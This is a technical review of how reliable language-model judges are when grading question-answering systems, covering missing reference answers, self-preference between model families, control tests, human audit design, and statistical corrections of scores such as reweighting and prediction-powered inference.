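
Some evaluators have gold answers for only part of a dataset, or none at all. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied this case in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first ran calibration experiments to test the judge's knowledge of the task. They then had it do the same kind of grading with and without the reference answer, and varied the reference's position in the prompt.

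Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. In the most extreme case, adding a reference changed 85 percent of the verdicts. A comparison with human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports error rates for a current frontier model. The study used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, and a program computed the gold answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4 percent of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then graded every answer both with and without the gold answer.

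| Judge | False accept rate, with gold | False accept rate, without | False reject rate, with gold | False reject rate, without | Reported accuracy, with gold | Reported accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 30.7% | 20.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 16.6% | 41.1% | 25.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 22.4% | 32.5% | 62.1% |

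The two small judges were too generous, but Claude's main problem was that it rejected almost a third of the correct answers. Its reported accuracy was still too high because there were about four times as many wrong answers as correct ones.

Giving Claude the passages that the systems had retrieved raised its kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576, compared with 0.982 when it had the gold answer. A few passages can't confirm a median calculated from hundreds of devices. With the passages, Claude rejected 33.2 percent of the correct answers and accepted 8.9 percent of the wrong ones, but these errors largely cancelled out, so the accuracy calculated from its grades was 20.8 percent, close to the true 20.4.

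Sources help more on simpler questions. On 500 pairs from a task where each question has a single answer, Kumar and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.645 for a judge with neither a source nor a reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. They note that part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference, though this repetition is the reason evaluators use one.

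#### Recognising an answer is easier than producing it

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why judges need references. It assumes that a judge without one has to solve the question itself and compare its solution with the candidate answer, so the judge can be no more reliable than its own answers. The low agreement in *No Free Labels* on questions the judges couldn't answer fits this model well.

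Models can sometimes recognise a fact they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the cure themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also kept this ability longer than the ability to name the cure. A judge's low score at answering questions is therefore a useful warning, but the judge may still verify answers better than it produces them.

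Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the facts and continued training. The models switched to naming the new answer, but when asked to verify, they confirmed both the old answer and the new one. The training data never stated that the old answer was no longer true, and real text often leaves this out too. A verifier without a gold answer could accept both Humala and a later president of Peru, which would make it a poor tool for finding outdated gold answers.

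An evaluator can check whether a verifier is reliable without gold answers by writing gold answers for a sample of questions and grading the sample with and without them, as Kranti and Vajjala recommend. If many verdicts change, the verdicts on the remaining questions aren't reliable either.

### Shared blind spots

A verifier can also miss an error because it has learned the same falsehood as the generator. The risk seems greatest when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model.

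*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. Each verifier saw a problem and a proposed answer, but not the gold answer. The study compared three cases: a model checking its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

Their main measure is verifier gain, the improvement from asking a generator for new answers until the verifier accepts one:

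$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

The verifier in the earlier example accepts 665 correct and 30 wrong answers from a generator that is right 70 percent of the time. Of the accepted answers, 95.7 percent are correct, which is 25.7 percentage points above the generator's accuracy.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training models to reason widened this difference. Even between families, a verifier accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled its own.

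The gains were smaller for factual questions than for puzzles and maths. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it.

#### Is it really self-preference?

Part of this result can be explained without assuming that a model favours its own writing. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 percent from DeepSeek, but in only 1 to 2 percent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work while answering has already removed the errors it can detect. The wrong answers that remain contain errors it can't detect, so it will accept them when asked again.

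A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better, which is a serious problem for studies that only count how often a judge prefers itself. Comparing false accept rates largely avoids this problem, because those rates cover only wrong answers. But a strong model's wrong answers may be harder for any judge to detect. The fairest test therefore gives the same wrong answers to an unrelated verifier of similar ability. Only the additional wrong answers that the related verifier accepts are evidence of self-preference.

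#### How much remains when there is a gold answer

A gold answer in the prompt should greatly reduce the effect of shared beliefs but may not eliminate it. Krumdick and colleagues found that even with expert references, judges on average accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, though the difference was smaller than with no reference or with one the judge had written. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier paper by Badshah and Sajjad, found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. It also found that judges could grade answers to questions they had themselves got wrong.

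On KGQAGen-10k, where GPT-4o-mini showed no obvious bias towards its own answers, it doesn't seem to have favoured other OpenAI models either. Among answers that failed exact match, it accepted 16.3 percent of DeepSeek's and the same share of GPT-4o's. This comparison is rough because the proportion of those answers that were actually correct may have differed between the two models.

Using a verifier from another company is sensible but doesn't make its errors independent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to its model family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 wrong verdicts by a decision model on medical responses. Three language models from different makers made the same error in 55.8 percent of their verdicts on these cases, about twice the 27.5 percent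 expected from independent judges.

If a grader accepts wrong answers more often from related generators than from unrelated ones, with people deciding which answers are wrong, that is a sign that it prefers its own model family. A higher overall acceptance rate is not enough to show this, because the related generator may be better.

### Which errors change the ranking

An error that affects every system equally lowers or raises all the scores but leaves their order alone. If each response has one answer, a generator whose true accuracy is *p* receives the score

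$$\text{reported score} = \text{FA} + (1 - \text{FA} - \text{FR})\,p$$

When all systems have the same error rates, a higher *p* gives a higher score as long as FA and FR add up to less than 1. With a false accept rate of 10 percent and a false reject rate of 5 percent, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.5, so detecting it takes more questions.

A grader's errors can change the ranking of systems when its error rate differs between them. In Han and colleagues' test, Claude, grading without gold answers, accepted 46.6 percent of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database, but only 6 to 11 percent of those from systems that searched text. This inflated the database system's score from 52.6 to 66.4 percent. Its rank didn't change, because it was already the best system. The two Qwen judges gave first place to a system that had no access to the literature and was right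 only 4.2 percent of the time. All six systems used Qwen3-14B to write their answers, so errors shared by the judges and the answering model may have contributed.

A grader that never accepts a wrong answer can still change how methods rank. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used 141 answers to compare several ways of turning a model's stated confidence into a probability. Exact match rejected 42 percent of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. With exact-match labels, the adjusted confidence scores looked clearly better than the raw ones, but human labels favoured the raw scores. Exact match tended to reject correct answers to which the adjusted scores gave less confidence. On a new set of questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

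Faulty gold answers can favour a system in a similar way. A system that reads the old graph will name Humala as Peru's president and be marked correct, while a system with newer information will be marked wrong. On WebQSP, the joint version of RoG has a Hit of 86.7 percent, although the audit found only 52 percent of the gold answers to be correct. If the audited sample is representative, at least 35 percent of the questions are counted as Hits against gold answers that the annotators faulted. Many of these Hits may still be valid, since an incomplete gold list can contain correct answers, but some probably give credit for answers that match the graph and are false.

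Human labels can lean towards one side too. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) compared two annotators' labels in six languages and found that the official gold labels matched the same annotator more often in every language. A separate reviewer's labels did not consistently match either annotator more often.

The table lists the errors in order, from those that usually shift all systems' scores together to those most likely to change the systems' ranking. This order is a judgement based on separate experiments and could differ for a particular dataset.

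| Error | Likely effect on a comparison |
|---|---|
| A wrong gold answer that no system gives | All systems lose the question, so the order stays the same. |
| The verifier overrules a gold answer | Systems that gave the same answer lose credit together, so the order rarely changes. |
| Self-preference with a gold answer present | Related systems may gain slightly, which matters only for close scores. |
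| An incomplete gold list | Systems that find more of the true answers lose precision, which can reverse an order by Macro-F1. |
| An outdated gold answer | Systems that read the old graph gain over systems with newer information. |
| No gold answer | Error rates can differ greatly between systems, and the worst system can come first. |

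## Testing the verifier against human labels and correcting the score

An evaluator who knows a verifier's error rates for each system can correct the scores, but measuring those rates takes human labels. Some faults show up without labels, so it makes sense to look for those first.

### Control tests that need no annotators

A control test uses answers for which the evaluator already knows the right verdict. Two such tests are almost free:

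- Submit the gold answer itself as the candidate. The verifier should accept it every time.
- Give each question the answer to a different question. The verifier should reject it, unless the two questions happen to share an answer, so a script has to leave those pairs out.

A failure usually points to a bug, such as swapped fields in the prompt or a script that finds "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT".

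In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) ran both kinds of test on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they used to grade a small question-answering model before and after training. Claude accepted all 9,144 answers that matched the gold answer exactly and rejected all 499 answers that they had moved to another question. When they had it regrade 500 answers with a reworded prompt, 97.4 percent got the same label.

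These results rule out gross faults but reveal little about hard cases. A moved answer is often the wrong kind of thing, such as a date where the question asks for a person, while a real generator's mistakes are more often the right kind of thing, like "Iris Murdoch". An exact copy of the gold answer doesn't test whether the verifier recognises an abbreviation. Regrading measures only consistency, since a verifier can make the same mistake twice. The count of 9,144 also overstates the evidence, because it includes answers from 13 runs on the same 3,000 questions, and the grader received identical answers to a question only once.

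Training raised the share of answers graded correct from 37.0 to 52.1 percent, but the share of exact matches stayed at about 32 percent. Since the grader accepted every exact match, the accepted answers with different wording must have grown from 4.5 to 19.9 percent of all answers. The whole gain therefore depends on the grader's verdicts on these harder cases, which neither control test covers. The gain may well be real, since Gan and colleagues attribute the flat exact-match score to the form of the answers, but they did not check the gain against human labels.

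Harder controls take only a little more work. For the question about *Possession*, a verifier should accept the alias "Antonia Susan Byatt" and reject both another British novelist and the answer "A. S. Byatt or Iris Murdoch". To make a control from a date, a script can change one digit. Someone should check the substitutes before using them, because gold lists are often incomplete and a substitute may be correct.

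### Automated stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND that builds such tests automatically. The evaluator supplies a dataset and a judge (a model with its grading instructions), and the tool produces variants of the responses. For example, it may change a response's formatting, paraphrase it, make it longer or shorter, or alter it so that the correct verdict is reversed. It handles both right-or-wrong verdicts and rating scales. In a trial of four judges on four benchmarks, covering safety, persuasion, misuse and agents, no judge was reliable on every benchmark, and simple formatting changes altered some verdicts. Dev and colleagues present the tool as a way to find a judge's weak points on a particular benchmark. That seems the right use for it, because a verifier that passes may still fail on kinds of answers that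 the variants don't include.

Another approach borrows from educational testing. Item response theory separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges by grading the same responses with several versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They model the chance that response *j* gets a score of at least *k* under prompt version *p* as

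$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

*θ* is the underlying quality of the response, *β* is the quality at which the judge moves up to the next score, and *α* is how sharply it does so. Because *θ* stays the same for every version of the prompt, differences in *α* and *β* show how much the wording of the prompt affects the scores. The method compares a judge with people only after the judge has passed two thresholds, one for consistency between prompts and one for the share of variation in estimated quality that is not noise.

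This method suits rating scales better than yes-or-no verdicts. On one yes-or-no question, whether a dialogue response was understandable, all seven judges had values from 0.34 to 0.53, well below the noise threshold of 0.7. That may only mean that four yes-or-no verdicts carry little information about a response. For a verifier with two labels, counting how many verdicts change between prompt versions is simpler and probably about as useful.

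### Designing the human audit

None of these tests gives the error rates on a system's real answers. For that, people have to label some of them:

1. Sample by verdict, system and answer type. If the verifier accepts 90 percent of answers, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 rejections, too few to study. Each system needs its own sample because a verifier can be far more lenient towards one system than another. Names, numbers and long lists also fail in different ways. Record how many answers each group contains, since the later calculations need these counts.
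2. Hide everything that could influence the annotators. They should see the question, the gold answers and the candidate answer, but not the verdict, the verifier's explanation or the name of the system.
3. Ask two questions about each answer: does it match a gold answer, and is it true? For "unicorn" as a supporter on the British coat of arms, the answers are no and yes. This separates the verifier's errors from errors in the gold file.
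4. Have two people label every answer independently. Compute their agreement before they discuss anything, then let them settle the differences.
5. Report the false accept rate and the false reject rate separately for each system.

An audit of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each of two systems covers 400 in total. At half a minute per answer, it takes each annotator a little over three hours.

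*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) followed most of this design. It studies how to detect false answers from diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text in steps. A small Qwen model, supplemented by string checks, graded those answers against gold lists. Two annotators labeled 120 answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts or explanations. They disagreed with each other on 7 answers, and the verifier disagreed with their final labels on 9. When people disagree nearly as often as the verifier errs, some of its apparent errors are probably debatable cases that a better prompt won't remove.

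### Why plain agreement misleads

The simplest summary of an audit is the share of answers on which the verifier and the humans agree, but this share can be high even when the verifier is useless. If 95 percent of a system's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts every answer agrees with the humans 95 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

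Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verifier accepted the same share of answers but chose them at random. For the verifier that accepts everything, both are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. The table shows results for two generators graded by the verifier from the earlier examples, which has a false reject rate of 5 percent and a false accept rate of 10 percent.

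| | 70% of answers correct | 95% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 93.5% | 94.75% |
| Expected by chance | 57.8% | 86.7% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The verifier's two error rates are the same in both columns, but kappa drops by 0.24. An evaluator therefore can't directly compare kappas from different systems. The error rates don't have this problem, so they are the main result of an audit and kappa is a useful extra.

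Plain agreement is just as misleading when most answers are wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) sampled about 1,000 answers per question from small open models, and wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. Depending on question type, exact match graded 98 to 99 percent of these answers correctly but found only 19 to 40 percent of the correct ones. For questions about who someone is married to, its accuracy was 99.1 percent, but the published counts give a kappa of about 0.32.

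### How little a small audit establishes

If a verifier's true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing a clean result is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Answers checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

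In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that their verifier agreed with the official extraction scripts on all 100 outputs they checked, half from a science benchmark and half from a mathematics one. With a sample of this size, the error rate could still be near 3 percent, and the comparison was with scripts rather than human labels.

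The limit is looser for each error rate taken separately. If the verifier makes no errors on 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, its false reject rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent and its false accept rate as high as 7.2 percent.

A small audit can look much stronger than it is. In *EverMemOS*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system for AI agents and used GPT-4o-mini as one of three judges. To validate this judge, they had five people label each of 25 answers from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations. Kappa was 0.891, with a 95 percent interval from 0.742 to 1.000, so the data are consistent with anything from fairly good to perfect agreement.

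Even this interval may be too narrow. The published accuracy of 98.4 percent is impossible with 25 answers, since a single error would give 96 percent, but it matches 123 of 125 individual human judgments. If the interval treats these judgments as independent, it overstates the evidence, because five people judging the same answer will mostly agree. The figures also fit a sample in which the judge rejected only 2 of the 25 answers. Such a sample would contain about two wrong answers, far too few to estimate a false accept rate.

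Choosing between verifiers takes more labels than showing that one of them is good. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five verifiers on 150 human-labeled answers to questions about long documents. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 97.3 percent, a difference of two answers. The paper chose the most accurate, Qwen3.6-Plus, but that difference is too small to show that it is better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which came last and cost about one seventeenth as much. The sample was large enough to show that all five were more accurate than an older grading pipeline, which was right 80 percent of the time.

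An evaluator can plan an audit by starting from the precision the comparison requires. Estimating a false accept rate of about 10 percent to within 4 points takes roughly 216 wrong answers, and correct answers in the sample don't count toward that number.

### Reweighting a balanced sample

Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers uses the annotators' time well, but it distorts the error rates because real verdicts are rarely balanced. Let *a* be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. In the audit, let *w* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong and *c* the share of rejected answers that are correct. Then

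$$\text{true score} = a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

$$\text{FA} = \frac{aw}{aw + (1-a)(1-c)}, \qquad \text{FR} = \frac{(1-a)c}{(1-a)c + a(1-w)}$$

Zhao and colleagues sampled 60 accepted and 60 rejected answers, and the judge's accuracy on these was 92.5 percent. They state that this figure describes the balanced sample. In the full data, the judge rejected 74 percent of the answers on average, ranging from 61 to 83 percent depending on the model and dataset.

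The published scores also imply that all nine errors were of the same kind, because no other split gives the reported Macro-F1 of 92.46 (averaged over the classes "correct" and "incorrect"). We can't tell from the scores whether the judge wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected those nine answers, and this makes a large difference. The table applies each possibility to data in which the judge accepts 26 percent of answers.

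| | All nine errors were false accepts | All nine errors were false rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the balanced sample | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy after reweighting | 96.1% | 88.9% |
| False accept rate | 5.0% | 0% |
| False reject rate | 0% | 29.9% |
| True share of correct answers | 22.1% | 37.1% |

The same audit result could come from a very good judge or from one that misses almost a third of the correct answers. Publishing the four counts (accepted and right, accepted and wrong, rejected and right, rejected and wrong) would let readers tell which.

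#### A worked case

Gekhman and colleagues did the reweighting and published the numbers. Their judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, graded only answers that had failed exact match. They labeled 540 answers that it had accepted and 540 that it had rejected, spread evenly over three generators and four types of question. These are the figures for the questions about marriage:

| Group | All answers | Labeled | Judge's errors | Estimated correct answers |
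|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 669 | none, assumed correct | – | 669 |
| Accepted by the judge | 2,887 | 135 | 6 | 2,757 |
| Rejected by the judge | 311,324 | 135 | 0 | 0 |

In the labeled sample, the judge accepted 6 of 141 wrong answers, a false accept rate of 4.3 percent. After reweighting, these 6 errors represent about 130 among more than 311,000 wrong answers, or 0.04 percent, so the unweighted rate was about a hundred times too high.

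The false reject rate is much less certain. The audit found no correct answers among the 135 rejected answers it checked, so the paper reports that the judge found 100 percent of the correct answers. But finding no errors in a sample of 135 is still consistent with an error rate as high as 2.2 percent, or about 6,800 of 311,324 answers. Exact match and the judge together found only about 3,400 correct answers, so they could have missed two thirds of the total.

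The true figure is probably much better than that. The audit also found no errors in the other three types of question, and if the judge misses correct answers at the same rate in all four, the limit falls to about 1,700. A better design would split the rejected answers again and use most of the labels on those that share a word with the gold answer, because missed matches are more likely among them.

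### Correcting an accept rate

Sometimes the error rates come from a separate audit, for example of the same system on an earlier set of questions. If each response has one answer, the evaluator can solve the earlier formula for the reported score to get the true share of correct answers, *p*, from the share that the verifier accepted, *q*:

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FA}}{1 - \text{FR} - \text{FA}}$$

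Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The verifier in the earlier examples accepted 69.5 percent of answers, so the formula gives (0.695 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.70, which is the true value.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the verifier rejects 5 percent of correct answers from both systems but accepts wrong answers from system B more often:

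| | Observed accept rate | False reject rate | False accept rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40/0.75 = 0.533 |
| System B | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.32/0.65 = 0.492 |

System B leads by 2 points before the correction and trails by 4 points after it. An evaluator who measured a single false accept rate of 0.25 for both systems would get 0.500 for A and 0.529 for B, and would still wrongly rank B first, by a wider margin than before the correction.

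The corrected scores are also less certain than the raw ones, because dividing by 0.75 or 0.65 magnifies every error in the inputs. A less accurate verifier would magnify them more. Suppose each system answered 1,000 questions and the audit covered 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each. If all the samples are independent, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 5.8 points. The difference is only 4.1 points, so the evaluator should report that the audit could not establish which system is better.

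The formula can return an impossible value. If the false accept rate is 0.10 and the observed accept rate is 0.08, the corrected score is negative. This can happen by chance when a system is nearly always wrong, or because the error rates were measured on a different kind of answer.

### Macro-F1 needs another method

The accept-rate formula does not work for Macro-F1. It assumes that any shortfall from a perfect score comes from wrong answers, which the verifier might accept by mistake. F1 also falls when the response omits gold answers, which the verifier does not judge.

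Suppose every question has five gold answers, like the one about Switzerland's neighbours, and a system always responds with a single correct one. Its true F1 is 2/(1+5), or 0.333. If the verifier has a false reject rate of 5 percent, the measured F1 averages 0.317. Putting this into the correction formula with a false accept rate of 10 percent gives 0.255, which is further from the true F1 than the uncorrected score. The formula subtracts false accepts that could not have happened, because the system gave no wrong answers.

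Relabeling whole questions is safer than using a more elaborate formula based on the length of each list, which would need the error rates to be the same for short and long lists. Annotators take a random sample of questions, decide which gold answer each item matches, and compute the F1 for each question. The correction is the average of the human F1 minus the verifier's F1 on these questions. In the *ListQA* audit, the correction for Claude Opus 4.7 is +0.028.

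Resampling shows how uncertain the corrected score is. A script randomly draws as many questions as the labeled sample contains, with replacement, and recomputes the corrected score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form an interval. The script has to draw whole questions because items in the same list tend to share the same errors. It should also resample the unlabeled questions in the same way, since they add some uncertainty too.

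### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Adding an average correction to a large set of automatic scores is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. With *N* questions that have only the verifier's score *f* and *n* questions that also have a human score *y*, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

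The average of the verifier's scores is precise but may be biased. Correcting it by the average difference between human and verifier scores removes the bias. The score can be a verdict, a Hit or an F1, so the same calculation works for every metric that averages over questions. Micro-F1 is calculated from pooled counts instead, but an evaluator can correct each count separately and then calculate F1 from the corrected counts.

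Suppose the verifier has graded 3,000 answers and people have labeled another 300. With the error rates from the earlier examples and a true score of 70 percent, the 300 human labels alone give an interval of about ±5.2 points. Adding the verifier's grades narrows the interval to ±3.3 points. Getting the same interval from human labels alone would take about 730 of them.

The method helps because the verifier is usually right, so the human labels have to account only for occasional disagreements, which vary much less than the answers themselves. A poor verifier makes the result noisier without biasing it, and a bad enough one can make it noisier than using the human labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the verdicts less weight when they are uninformative.

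The labeled questions must be a random sample of the questions in the evaluation. If the audit oversamples rejections, each difference needs a weight that restores the real proportions. The labels must also be for answers from the system whose score they correct, for the same reason that a shared false accept rate failed for systems A and B.

### What to report

A reader who sees only "accuracy, judged by a language model" can't tell whether a two-point difference comes from the systems or from the verifier. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats a judge's reliability as several separate properties, including agreement with human labels, resistance to biases, whether different judges make the same errors, and whether outsiders can audit the procedure. For auditing, it looks at whether the script could read the judge's output, what the script did when it couldn't,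 and any intermediate verdicts.

That fallback rule differs between papers. Gan and colleagues asked the grader again, up to three times, when it returned no valid label, and counted the six answers that still had none as wrong. Zhao and colleagues marked an answer as incorrect whenever the judge's output was not valid JSON, a structured data format.

The following table lists what a report should state, with invented values for one system on a test with single answers.

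| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Dated model version, temperature 0, verdict only, full prompt in the appendix |
| Verifier's input | Question, gold answers with aliases, extracted answer |
| Questions | 2,000, none left out |
| Unreadable verdicts | 8 after three retries, counted as wrong |
| Control tests | Accepted 500 of 500 gold answers, rejected 291 of 300 wrong answers of the same type |
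| Audit sample | 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers, two blind annotators |
| Agreement between annotators | 96%, kappa 0.92, before discussion |
| Audit counts | 12 of the accepted answers were wrong, 10 of the rejected answers were correct |
| Error rates after reweighting | False accepts 12.8%, false rejects 2.2% |
| Raw score | 70.0% |
| Corrected score | 67.3%, with a 95% interval from 64.2 to 70.4% |

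If questions have several gold answers, the report also needs Hit, Macro-F1, the average number of answers per response, and a score correction based on the relabeled questions. Publishing the verdicts and human labels with the table lets others repeat the correction or grade the same answers with a different verifier.
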